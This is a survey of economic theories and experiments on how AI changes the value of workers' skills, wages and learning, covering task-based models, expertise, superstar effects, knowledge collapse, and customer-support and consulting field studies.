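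### General skills in unusual proportions

In 2009 Edward Lazear suggested that all skills may be general, meaning useful at more than one firm, but that each firm gives them different weights. A small company that sells tax software wants someone who knows both tax law and programming. Many other employers want one or the other, but few want both in the same proportions, so the worker would earn less elsewhere.

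Suppose a firm gives coding a weight of 0.7 and client handling a weight of 0.3. A worker with 10 units of coding and 4 of client handling is worth 7 plus 1.2, or 8.2. AI then does much of the coding, and the weights shift to 0.4 and 0.6.

| Worker | Units of coding | Units of client handling | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 10 | 4 | 8.2 | 6.4 | −22% |
| All-rounder | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 | none |
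| Client specialist | 4 | 10 | 5.8 | 7.6 | +31% |

The coder has the same skills and works at the same firm as before. In this firm, AI substitutes for coding skill and complements client handling. Because the weights add up to one in both periods, the example leaves out any general rise in productivity. If AI also made everyone in the firm more productive, that rise would have to be 28% for the coder to get back to 8.2.

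The coder's pay also depends on what other firms do. Suppose they weight the two skills equally, so that the coder is worth 7 to them, and the current firm splits the difference by paying 7.6. If AI changes the weights only at the current firm, the coder leaves for a job paying 7. The coder loses 0.6, and the firm loses its margin of 0.6. If every firm moves the same weight from coding to clients, the coder is worth 6.4 at the current firm and 5.2 elsewhere. Splitting the difference now gives a wage of 5.8, so the coder loses 1.8 while the firm keeps its margin of 0.6. The worker and the firm share the loss when only that firm's methods change, as in Becker's theory, but the worker bears it when the whole market changes.

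The analysis so far holds the worker's skills fixed. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) treats fixed skills as one end of a range. At the other end, workers can freely shift their effort between tasks as technology changes. The more easily the coder can switch to handling clients, the smaller and shorter the loss.

### When AI changes what a job consists of

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) built a similar idea into a model they could estimate. They call a shift in a job's tasks "job transformation", which was happening long before AI. After the power loom arrived, weavers kept working in large numbers but spent more of their time fixing machines and watching several looms at once.

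In the model an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and whoever takes the job has to do all of them, including those they are bad at. Each worker has a separate skill in each task and picks an occupation accordingly. Leaving out a random term, the log wage that person $i$ would earn in occupation $o$ is

$$w_{i,o} = \mu_o + \sum_{\tau} A_{o,\tau}\, s_{i,\tau}$$

Here $s_{i,\tau}$ is the log of the person's skill at task $\tau$, and $A_{o,\tau}$ is the share of working time spent on that task. The term $\mu_o$ covers whatever affects everyone in the occupation equally, such as the price of its output.

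Now a machine takes over one task. In an example that Freund and Mann gave in 2026, the four tasks of a job take 20, 40, 10 and 30% of the time. After AI automates the first, the others expand in proportion to 50, 12.5 and 37.5%. The change in a worker's log wage that comes from this shift is

$$A_{o,\tau^*}\Bigl(\sum_{\tau \neq \tau^*} A'_{o,\tau}\, s_{i,\tau} - s_{i,\tau^*}\Bigr)$$

where $\tau^*$ is the automated task and $A'$ are the new time shares. In words, it is the automated share of the job times the gap between the worker's average skill at what is left and their skill at what has gone. Someone 50 log points better at the automated task than at the rest loses 20% of 50, or 10 log points, which is a little under 10% of pay. Someone 50 log points worse at it gains 10. Everyone in the occupation also gets the same change in $\mu_o$, which may be positive or negative.

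Nobody observes these skills directly, so Freund and Mann inferred them from wages and job choices. If a person has worked as a software engineer and as an economist, they can infer the person's coding skill from the first wage and then their writing skill from the second. The data come from the survey that Deming used to track the graduate pay premium. For the time shares, they sorted about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, a database of American occupations, into 38 groups and had a language model estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each group. A single group takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations.

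The 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now do the work. People who chose office jobs because they were good at processing information move to their next-best occupation and take large pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating people stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to newcomers who used to avoid these jobs because they were poor at the tasks AI now does.

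In the 2026 version, prices adjust, and the largest losses fall on a different group, workers who stay in highly exposed occupations. Some workers in this group also gain the most. Freund and Mann call the losers "trapped" because the same change has reduced what they could earn in the jobs they would most likely move to, as happens to the coder when every firm changes its weights.

AI exposure is a score for how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. In this version, moderate exposure raises pay on average and high exposure lowers it. With moderate exposure, AI tends to take over side tasks and leave people more time for what they do best. With high exposure, it takes over the work that drew them to the job. The returns to social skills and non-routine manual skills rise, while the return to analytical skills falls. Because high earners tend to have more analytical skill,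 low earners do slightly better than high earners.

Freund and Mann estimate skills from data on wages and job moves, and their estimates pass a fair historical test. When they put in how jobs changed around 2000, the model reproduced the rise in the return to social skills that Deming and others had measured. They call the AI analysis an "if-then" exercise. They take published ratings of which tasks a language model could fully automate and assume that AI automates exactly that share of each task group. Workers in the model also never learn anything new, so a clerk who is bad with customers never improves.

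A further assumption is that a job's tasks stay together, so that a worker who no longer has to review documents gets more of the other work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), which studies job advertisements on an online marketplace, cites a model by Garicano, Li and Wu in which AI can instead remove one task from a loosely tied bundle and leave a narrower job. As of November 2026, direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects was still limited.

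### When AI makes tasks easier

AI can also make a task less demanding while leaving it to the worker. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, separate three effects. Automation means a machine does the task. Augmentation means everyone does it faster. Simplification means the task needs less skill, which helps only people who previously lacked the required skill.

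Their workers have five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each task requires a certain level of each skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. Higher skill makes people somewhat more productive at everything. Falling short of a requirement carries an extra penalty, which multiplies productivity by

$$e^{-\eta\, g^2}$$

where $g$ is the number of levels by which the worker falls short. Althoff and Reichardt estimate $\eta$ at 0.044, so being one level short in one skill costs 4.3% of productivity. The penalty grows with the square of the gap. The table works out what happens when AI lowers the requirement by one level.

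| Levels short before | Productivity before (fully qualified = 100) | Productivity after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 1 | 96 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 84 | 96 | 14% |
| 3 | 67 | 84 | 25% |

Simplification therefore brings less-skilled workers into jobs they couldn't get before, where they compete with existing workers. In the model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most.

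Simplification also harms workers later, because they learn less on the job. In this model, people learn by doing tasks somewhat above their level, and they learn more slowly when a task is far too hard. If AI lowers the requirement to the level a worker has already reached, the worker learns nothing from the task. Rosen's apprentice carpenter accepted lower pay for a job in which he learned a lot, whereas a worker whose job is simplified by AI earns more at first but learns less, and did not choose that trade.

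Althoff and Reichardt run the model under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. With moderate progress, average wages end up 28% higher. Augmentation adds 22% and automation 8%, while simplification takes away about 3%, because workers lose more from the skills they never acquire than they gain from the help. The gains go mainly to low earners and are close to zero for the top 1%. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, compared with 13% under slow progress and 33% under rapid progress. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

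Skill pays less in this future, and verbal skill loses the most value. Each extra level of verbal skill reduces a new worker's benefit from AI by the equivalent of 0.8% of wages, while manual and mathematical skills lose the least value. Degrees in engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value relative to degrees in law, political science and philosophy. These changes are small compared with the overall gain, so a verbally gifted person is still better off than without AI, but has a smaller lead over other people.

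The penalty for falling short, the speed of learning and the value of each skill come from test scores, wages and job histories in the same American survey, up to 2022. People in the model avoid changing occupation as if it meant a 29% pay cut, a figure that also comes from these data. It includes anything that keeps people in their occupation, so it doesn't measure occupation-specific skill alone.

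Althoff and Reichardt estimated what AI can do by having language models rate each of 19,530 tasks. The models were Qwen 2.5, gpt-oss and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the moderate scenario, AI saves an average of 25% of working time, can do 22% of tasks by itself and most often lowers a skill requirement by one level. Althoff and Reichardt checked some of these ratings against human experts and experiments and found reasonable agreement. This agreement supports the ratings of today's AI more than those of future AI.

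Job advertisements provide a check on simplification that doesn't rely on forecasts. After 2022, employers began asking for less expertise in the occupations rated as facing the most simplification, measured by how often specialist words appear in the advertisements. By early 2026, this measure had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations, with no sign of a trend before ChatGPT. This fits the model well, although employers may also have changed how they write advertisements once chatbots could draft them.

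The size of the gains is much less certain than their direction. People with less skill have been slower to take up AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting it, based on who uses AI now, the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. Inequality still falls, by 15% on the same measure. Their findings on particular skills and degrees have also changed between versions, so it would be unwise to choose a degree based on them. In November 2025 they reported that the return to mathematical skill would rise and that engineers' and architects' wages would fall outright. In the June 2026 version, the returns to all five skills fall, and engineering and architecture are among the degrees that gain.

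### Why the two models disagree about social skills

In both models, low earners gain more than high earners, and manual skill keeps its value better than most skills. But the return to social skills rises in Freund and Mann's model and falls in Althoff and Reichardt's, mainly because they make different assumptions about what AI does. In Freund and Mann's scenario, AI takes over information processing, and the remaining work involves more dealing with people, which is as hard as before. In Althoff and Reichardt's, AI also makes the remaining work easier, so being good at it is less of an advantage. Economists cannot settle this with wage data from before 2022. They would need to know whether AI coaching narrows the gap between a nervous negotiator and a good one.

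The two papers also disagree about automation. Freund and Mann find that it creates large winners and losers within a single occupation, while Althoff and Reichardt find that it barely changes relative wages. They probably differ partly because of how finely they measure skill. Freund and Mann use 38 groups of tasks, so one clerk can be good at keeping records and another at serving customers. Althoff and Reichardt use five broad skills, so the two clerks may look identical, and a shift from records to customers then affects them equally.

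How much workers lose also depends on which other jobs they can move into. In the model in RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, language models raise real incomes by about 8.7%, and real wages rise in every occupation. The number of scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, while jobs for mechanics and in transport grow by almost 1.5%. These moves narrow the gaps between occupations, which would be wider if moving were harder. Fan's *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) compares 306 occupations by the cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills they use, and in its model workers move less readily between occupations whose skills differ more. A technician whose skills are mostly cognitive may therefore find it hard to move into the growing transport jobs.

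### When one job prepares people for another

A worker's current tasks may also be a poor guide to their future, because people use early jobs to qualify for later ones. In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) used a large collection of LinkedIn profiles to show that young people move quickly into better-paid, less routine occupations within their first ten years of work. A financial analyst may become a financial manager, and a programmer may go on to run a software team. In both cases, the first job is fairly exposed to AI and the second is less so. A 24-year-old analyst's current job therefore overstates how exposed their career is as a whole, as long as they can still move up to manager.

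In Gaur's model, young workers choose a first occupation partly for what it teaches, and the pattern of job moves in the profiles indicates which jobs prepare people for which others. Skill is then specific to a career path, which is wider than an occupation but narrower than the labour market. Two occupations on the same path can be complements in supply. For example, if managers' pay rises, more young people want to become analysts, even if analysts' pay stays the same.

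Gaur finds that automating one occupation can also lead firms to automate more of the occupations above it on the career path. One likely reason is that if fewer people start as analysts, fewer are ready to manage ten years later, so managers become expensive and firms have more reason to automate part of their work. Automating analysts' jobs may therefore expose managers who left those jobs years ago, even if AI could not profitably do the managers' own tasks at first.

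Gaur also finds an opposing effect, because young people who see an occupation losing ground start in a different one. Over time, this spreads the gains more evenly across people with different skills and weakens the link between an occupation's exposure and its relative pay. These results are based on real career moves, but the automation shocks are hypothetical, as in the other two models. People who have already started their careers can't adjust in this way. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, the gains from AI vary most among older workers, only some of whom happen to have skills and occupations that are in demand in the new economy.

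## When does AI replace a skill, and when does it make the skill more valuable?

Whether a young analyst gains from AI depends partly on whether AI takes over the easy or the hard part of the job. It also depends on whether AI can finish work alone or only answer questions. Economists have built theories around both differences, and these theories conflict on who gains. Most of the skills in these theories are general in Becker's sense, though some are specific to a task.

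### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions. In the United States the median guard earned $36,370 a year and the median controller $137,380, according to Autor and Thompson's lecture *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024). Almost any adult could do the guard's job, while few could do the controller's.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, turn this contrast into a theory of automation. They rank all tasks on one scale of difficulty. A person with expertise $e$ can do every task up to level $e$ and none above it. As in Freund and Mann's model, whoever takes a job must do all its tasks that machines don't do. If machines can do every expert task up to level $I$, a person can work in an occupation whose hardest task is at level $\varphi$ only if

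$$\varphi \le \max\{e, I\}$$

Suppose machines improve from level 0.4 to level 0.6. Someone with expertise of 0.8 keeps a job that few others can do, and their pay rises because they produce more now that machines handle more of its simple tasks. Someone at 0.5 used to earn a premium for expertise that is no longer scarce, and their pay drops as others enter the occupation. Someone at 0.3 never earned that premium and gains a little as the whole economy produces more. In this model, such improvements always raise total output and always reduce some workers' pay.

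In Freund and Mann's model, workers gain or lose according to their own mix of skills. In Autor and Thompson's, pay also depends on how many other people could do the work that remains, so they expect pay and employment to move in opposite directions. If automation removes an occupation's expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Removing the simple tasks instead raises pay and lowers employment relative to other occupations.

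Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks, and much of their remaining work was counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
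|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the theory across 303 American occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in each description. A rare word that appears mainly in one field, such as "elasticity", counts as a sign of expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare but counts for less, because writers use it in many fields.

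A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 18% higher pay relative to other occupations, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5% lower relative employment. When the number of tasks in an occupation grew by 10%, its relative pay rose by about 3% and its relative employment by 14%.

Actual changes in expertise were small, however. Clerical and administrative work gained more expertise than any other broad group, but only about 0.12 standard deviations over 38 years. Autor and Thompson estimate that this would raise pay by about 2%, so the 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay probably had other causes too.

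To better isolate cause and effect, they calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks. Pay grew faster in occupations that stood to gain expertise than in those that stood to lose it. The evidence on employment is weaker, because it fits the theory only after they drop four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators. They drop these because the model assumes that every occupation keeps some simple work that machines can't do, but AI may create more cases like the telephone operators.

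The data also don't show whether pay changed because the price of a skill changed or because different people took the jobs. If less expert people enter an occupation, its average pay falls even if no existing worker takes a pay cut. Autor and Thompson found signs of both but could not separate them precisely. They also acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become so productive that firms needed fewer of them, which would reduce employment without any shortage of qualified people.

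Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the same reasoning to AI. Two occupations with the same AI exposure can move in opposite directions if AI takes the simple tasks in one and the expert tasks in the other. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) faults most task-based models for assuming that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. Autor and Thompson's formal model also leaves out new tasks, though their data include them. New tasks matter because new kinds of work create new expertise that employers pay extra for, as Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*

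### AI as a colleague and AI as an adviser

In many firms, beginners handle ordinary cases and pass the difficult ones to an expert. Ide and Talamàs (2025) model how AI affects such firms in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. The knowledge in their model is tacit, so an expert has to spend time on each question. AI can learn this knowledge from examples, and a firm can then run many copies of the AI at once.

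A person's knowledge, $z$, is the share of problems they can solve. Workers ask an expert about the rest, and each question takes a fraction $h$ of the time that a worker spends on a problem. One expert can therefore support

$$n(z) = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

workers. Take workers who solve 40% of problems, an expert who solves 90%, and $h$ equal to one half. Each worker asks about 60% of problems and so takes up 30% of the expert's time, which means the expert can support 3.3 workers. With the expert's help, they solve 90% of their problems, or 3.0 in all. Working separately, the same people would solve only 2.2.

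The next case adds an AI that solves 60% of problems and can work alone. Computing power is plentiful in the model, so a copy rents for only what it could produce by itself, 0.6. An expert gets fewer questions from each copy and so can supervise five. Together they solve 4.5 problems, and the expert earns 1.5 after paying 3.0 in rent.

Suppose instead that the AI can give advice but can't work on problems itself. A copy that nobody consults produces nothing, and because there is more computing power than people need for advice, its rent falls to zero. Anyone who consults the AI solves 60% of problems and earns 0.6, including someone who could solve none alone.

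These changes also affect everyone else's pay, because firms compete for workers and experts. The table shows the model's wages when $h$ is one half and equal numbers of people have each level of knowledge. Pay is in units of one solved problem.

| Share of problems the person can solve | Before AI | AI solves 60% and works alone | AI solves 60% and only advises | AI solves 85% and works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
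| 0% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 1.14 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 2.00 |

When the AI that can solve 60% of problems works alone, the worker who can solve 40% loses 13% of their pay. The AI competes for the same work, and the best experts leave to supervise it, so the worker's questions go to someone who can solve 80% of problems instead of 92%. The expert who can solve 90% of problems earns 32% more.

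When the same AI only advises, the worker instead gains 11% and the expert loses 18%, because experts now compete with free advice. The worker who solves 40% gains without using the AI. Human experts are still more helpful, but they have to offer this worker more than the 0.60 that anyone can earn with the AI's help.

If a better AI works alone and solves 85% of problems, the worker who can solve 40% gains and the expert who can solve 90% loses. The expert can now solve few problems that the AI can't, while the least knowledgeable workers can use it as an adviser. People who can solve every problem still gain. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI that works alone always lowers the pay of people who can solve exactly the same problems as it can. As AI improves, the losses therefore shift to more knowledgeable workers, as they do in Autor and Thompson's model.

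Total output is higher when AI can work alone, so a rule that limits AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also lower output. Most real systems fall between working entirely alone and only giving advice. For example, Harvey, a legal AI product, can review documents but can't argue a case in court.

The predictions hold only if there is more work than people and AI can do together. Ide and Talamàs find that otherwise everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable people also stop benefiting if AI can solve every problem, because they then have nothing to add.

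In some experiments, AI helps beginners more than experts. These results fit the model's predictions for AI that gives advice, but they can't show what happens to beginners' pay when AI does the work itself.

### When good advice weakens learning

In Ide and Talamàs's model, people's knowledge is fixed. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies how AI's advice changes how much people learn, and how this affects the knowledge everyone shares.

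The paper distinguishes general knowledge, which a whole community can use, from context-specific knowledge about one person's situation. MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, gives the example of investing in its summary, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). General knowledge covers how shares and bonds work, while context-specific knowledge covers an investor's tolerance for risk, other income and plans. These categories differ from Becker's general and firm-specific skills.

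People need both general and specific knowledge to make good decisions, and the same effort produces both. A software engineer who tracks down an unusual fault mainly wants to repair one system, but may also learn something that would help thousands of other engineers. The engineer gets the full benefit of the repair but almost none of the value that the lesson has for others.

In the model, a person's payoff is

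$$U = \Delta_G\,G(X) + \Delta_X\,G(X)\,G(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = y_0 + \lambda e + \tau$$

Here $X$ is the accuracy of shared general knowledge, and $Y$ is the accuracy of the person's knowledge of their own situation. The function $G$ converts accuracy into the chance of being right. $\Delta_G$ is the value of general knowledge alone, and $\Delta_X$ is the extra value of being right about both. $Y$ comes from what the person already knows, $y_0$, their learning effort, $e$, and the AI's advice, $\tau$. The last term in the payoff is the cost of effort, which rises faster when $\alpha$ is higher.

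Shared knowledge complements a person's own effort because the chance of being right about both the general knowledge and one's own situation is the product $G(X)G(Y)$. If general knowledge is right 80% of the time, becoming 10 percentage points more likely to be right about one's own situation raises the chance of getting both right by 8 points. If general knowledge is right only 40% of the time, the same improvement adds 4 points. The AI's advice instead substitutes for effort, because someone who already has accurate advice gains less from studying their own case.

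Shared knowledge then changes from one period to the next:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G N e_t} + \Sigma^2$$

$N$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\lambda_G$ is how much each person's effort adds to the pool, and $\Sigma^2$ is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge out of date. When AI reduces effort, people add less new knowledge to replace what goes out of date. With less shared knowledge, people gain less from effort, so they learn even less.

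Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the return to it falls, which the model measures by an elasticity, $1/(\alpha-1)$. Below four, shared knowledge shrinks but settles at a positive level, while above four it can fall to zero. If the AI is accurate enough, that collapse happens regardless of how much knowledge the community starts with. If it is less accurate, only communities that start with too little knowledge collapse. An elasticity of four is high: a 10% fall in the return to effort would reduce effort by about a third.

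In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, long-run welfare is highest when AI accuracy is limited, whether or not a complete collapse is possible. They therefore consider a rule that deliberately makes personalised advice less accurate. Better ways of pooling human knowledge always raise welfare in the model.

As evidence that AI reduces contributions to shared knowledge, they cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and on parts of Wikipedia that ChatGPT can replace. This supports the first step of the argument but doesn't show that the spiral follows. Some of the missing posts might have repeated answers that were already available.

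Fetzer, in *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, finds the argument convincing and stresses that when an answer is easy to get, people have less reason to retrace how somebody reached it. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, that AI may itself produce general knowledge, and that a rule to make advice worse is politically unrealistic. It also points to a long history of similar alarms about earlier technologies.

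The objection that AI can produce general knowledge is the strongest, because AI already does so in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar show in an extension of their model that a steady flow of reliable knowledge from AI prevents shared knowledge from falling to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Collapse also becomes less likely when contributions to shared knowledge fall less sharply than effort. If halving effort reduces contributions by only about 30%, the elasticity has to exceed eight for the same trap to exist.

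In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice about effort, and that generations don't overlap. Robbins argues that adding an older generation would change the results on collapse. Knowledge already passes from one generation to the next in the model, so the older generation would have to do more than hand it on. It could do so by teaching, or by keeping knowledge up to date for reasons other than its own immediate payoff.

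The critics in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* agree with Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar that better pooling is the remedy. But the design of the pool matters. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find that replacing several specialised AI systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one area.

### One expert, many customers

AI can also let an expert serve more customers. Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why this can concentrate earnings at the top of a profession. It can do so only if customers don't see several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent performance, and if the expert's costs rise less than in proportion to the number of customers. Recording, for example, let singers reach millions of listeners with the effort of one performance.

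Suppose ten tax advisers each serve 100 clients and could earn 2,000 a year in other work. Nine are equally good and charge 20 per client. Clients value the tenth adviser's work at 10 more, so the tenth charges 30 and earns 3,000. AI then lets each adviser serve 500 clients. Competition lowers the ordinary fee to 4, which still gives an adviser with 500 clients 2,000 a year. The tenth adviser charges 14 and earns 7,000. If there are still only 1,000 clients, two advisers can serve them all and the other eight leave the profession.

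The best adviser's lead in earnings is the extra value per client multiplied by the number of clients. If the extra value is 10 and AI raises the number of clients from 100 to 500, the lead grows from $10 \times 100 = 1{,}000$ to $10 \times 500 = 5{,}000$. But AI may also improve the work of ordinary advisers. If that cuts the extra value to 2 per client, the lead is $2 \times 500 = 1{,}000$, the same as before. AI therefore creates superstars only if it extends experts' reach by a larger factor than it narrows the difference in quality.

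In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that works alone also raises experts' pay by letting each expert support more work. Before AI, an expert who can solve 90% of problems supports about three workers. With AI, the same expert supports five copies of the AI, so each extra bit of knowledge improves more output. However, clients may also stop hiring human advisers and buy advice directly from an AI system. The company selling that system would then reach the most clients, and the concentrated earnings would go to its owners.

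### Telling the theories apart

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about AI's knowledge. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that AI supplies codified knowledge, which leaves tacit judgment scarce. Ide and Talamàs assume that AI acquires tacit knowledge too, so judgment is no safer from replacement than other skills. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar expect AI to discourage learning because its advice is tailored to each person's situation. If AI mainly supplied better general knowledge, their model would predict more human effort.

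The theories also differ on what AI can do without a person. Suppose a tax office buys an AI that is better than its junior staff and worse than its partners. If the AI can complete returns alone, it competes with the juniors, and the partners can supervise many copies of it. If a person has to prepare every return, the AI helps the juniors and competes with the partners' advice. Rosen's result instead requires that AI save the partners' time while clients still want the best partner.

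Data on pay and employment can test Autor and Thompson's theory. If AI removes an occupation's simple tasks, the occupation's pay should rise and its employment fall relative to other occupations. If both fall, a drop in demand is a better explanation. The occupations in which Althoff and Reichardt found employers asking for less expertise would be a good test. If AI has made that work easier, Autor and Thompson would expect those occupations to employ more people at lower relative pay.

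Researchers could test Ide and Talamàs's theory by comparing places that have the same AI but different rules about whether it may act alone. The pay gap between experts and beginners should widen where AI can complete the work and narrow where it can only advise. Comparing neighbouring firms would be less useful, because they hire from the same labour market and so have to pay similar wages.

The best evidence for Rosen's theory would be that experts serve more customers on average while the leading experts earn a growing share of income. If experts serve more customers but their earnings become more equal, AI has probably narrowed differences in quality.

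The theory of knowledge collapse is the hardest to test early, because its first visible effect is that people make better decisions. Researchers would have to follow a field in which knowledge changes quickly and see whether people stop adding to public knowledge and later make worse decisions even with AI's help. They could measure the elasticity of effort sooner, by changing the reward for learning and recording how much people study. The results would also help them judge Ide and Talamàs's prediction for AI that only advises. Their model holds knowledge fixed, so if beginners learn much less when they have an AI adviser, their gain in pay may not last.

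## Does AI help beginners or experts more?

Most experiments on generative AI have tested tools that give advice and leave the work to people. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts that such tools help beginners and reduce experts' lead. The experiments usually measure how well people do a task with the tool, not how much they earn. In most of them, weaker workers improved more than stronger ones. Some of the clearest exceptions come from work in which people had to judge whether the advice was good. Skill in these studies usually means skill at one kind of task, and many employers may want that skill.

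### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. From late 2020, the company gave a growing number of them an AI assistant that used GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

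Agents got the assistant at different times, partly because only two people ran the training sessions, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about two. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, and 36% for the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

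New agents who had the assistant from the start improved faster than those without it, though both groups began at about 1.8 problems solved an hour. Agents with the assistant reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. These are raw averages for different people, so part of the difference may reflect who got the assistant.

When the AI assistant occasionally failed, agents had to work without its suggestions. During these failures, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it. After three months of use, agents still finished chats more quickly than before, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. These agents had apparently learned some of what made them faster, although failures were rare and the records for those hours cover only how long chats took, not whether the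 agent solved the problem.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found bigger losses among the best workers. In early 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of 5,940 customer-service agents on its shopping site. All of them had been in the job for less than a year, so even the stronger agents were not veterans. On a five-point scale, access to the assistant raised customers' ratings of the weakest fifth of agents by 0.81 points and lowered their ratings of the strongest fifth by 0.28. With access, the strongest agents' customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often.

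Ni and colleagues suggest that the strongest agents' ratings fell because the assistant disrupted how they worked. Agents handle several chats at once, and the strongest ones began to spend longer away from each customer and to answer more slowly. Overuse probably doesn't explain the drop, because they used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest agents. If the whole drop had come from the chats in which they used it, ratings there would have had to fall by about 1.5 points. That is a lot for a suggested reply to cause, so the disruption may have spread to their other chats.

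### Writing, consulting and education

Two 2023 studies that shaped later research found that AI helped weaker performers more. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professional writing tasks to 444 college graduates and let some of them use ChatGPT, which saved time and raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, quality rose by about 43% for consultants who started out weaker and 17% for those in the top half. On tasks beyond its abilities, AI could make results worse.

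Employers or professions had already selected all these workers, which removes much of the variation in skill found among people in general. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 with different amounts of education. Each received an email from an imaginary boss, for example at a café, and had to use a short report to identify a problem and suggest a solution. A randomly chosen group could use a GPT-4.1 assistant. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the average for less educated people who worked without AI set to zero.

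| Education | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half of a college-level course | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More than half of a college-level course | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Less educated people with AI did far better than more educated people without it. An AI system marked the answers and might have favoured AI-written text, but its marks agreed closely with those of two economics students who marked a sample without knowing who had used AI. About 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI probably used it anyway, so the experiment may understate the gains.

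Everyone then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated people who had used AI earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had done more than copy its answers. They still scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used it. People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good emails however much effort they made, but did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task.

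### What a narrower gap means

Suppose a beginner solves two problems an hour and a veteran solves three, so experience adds one problem an hour. If AI raises the beginner's output to 2.7 and leaves the veteran's at three, experience adds only 0.3. AI has replaced most of the veteran's experience on that task. If pay for the task followed output, the extra pay for experience would fall, and AI would be a substitute for experience.

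A larger percentage gain can be a smaller absolute gain. The weaker consultants at Boston Consulting Group improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%, but if the stronger ones had started out more than two and a half times as good, they would have gained more in absolute terms. Among support agents and Argentine adults, the gap also narrowed in absolute terms.

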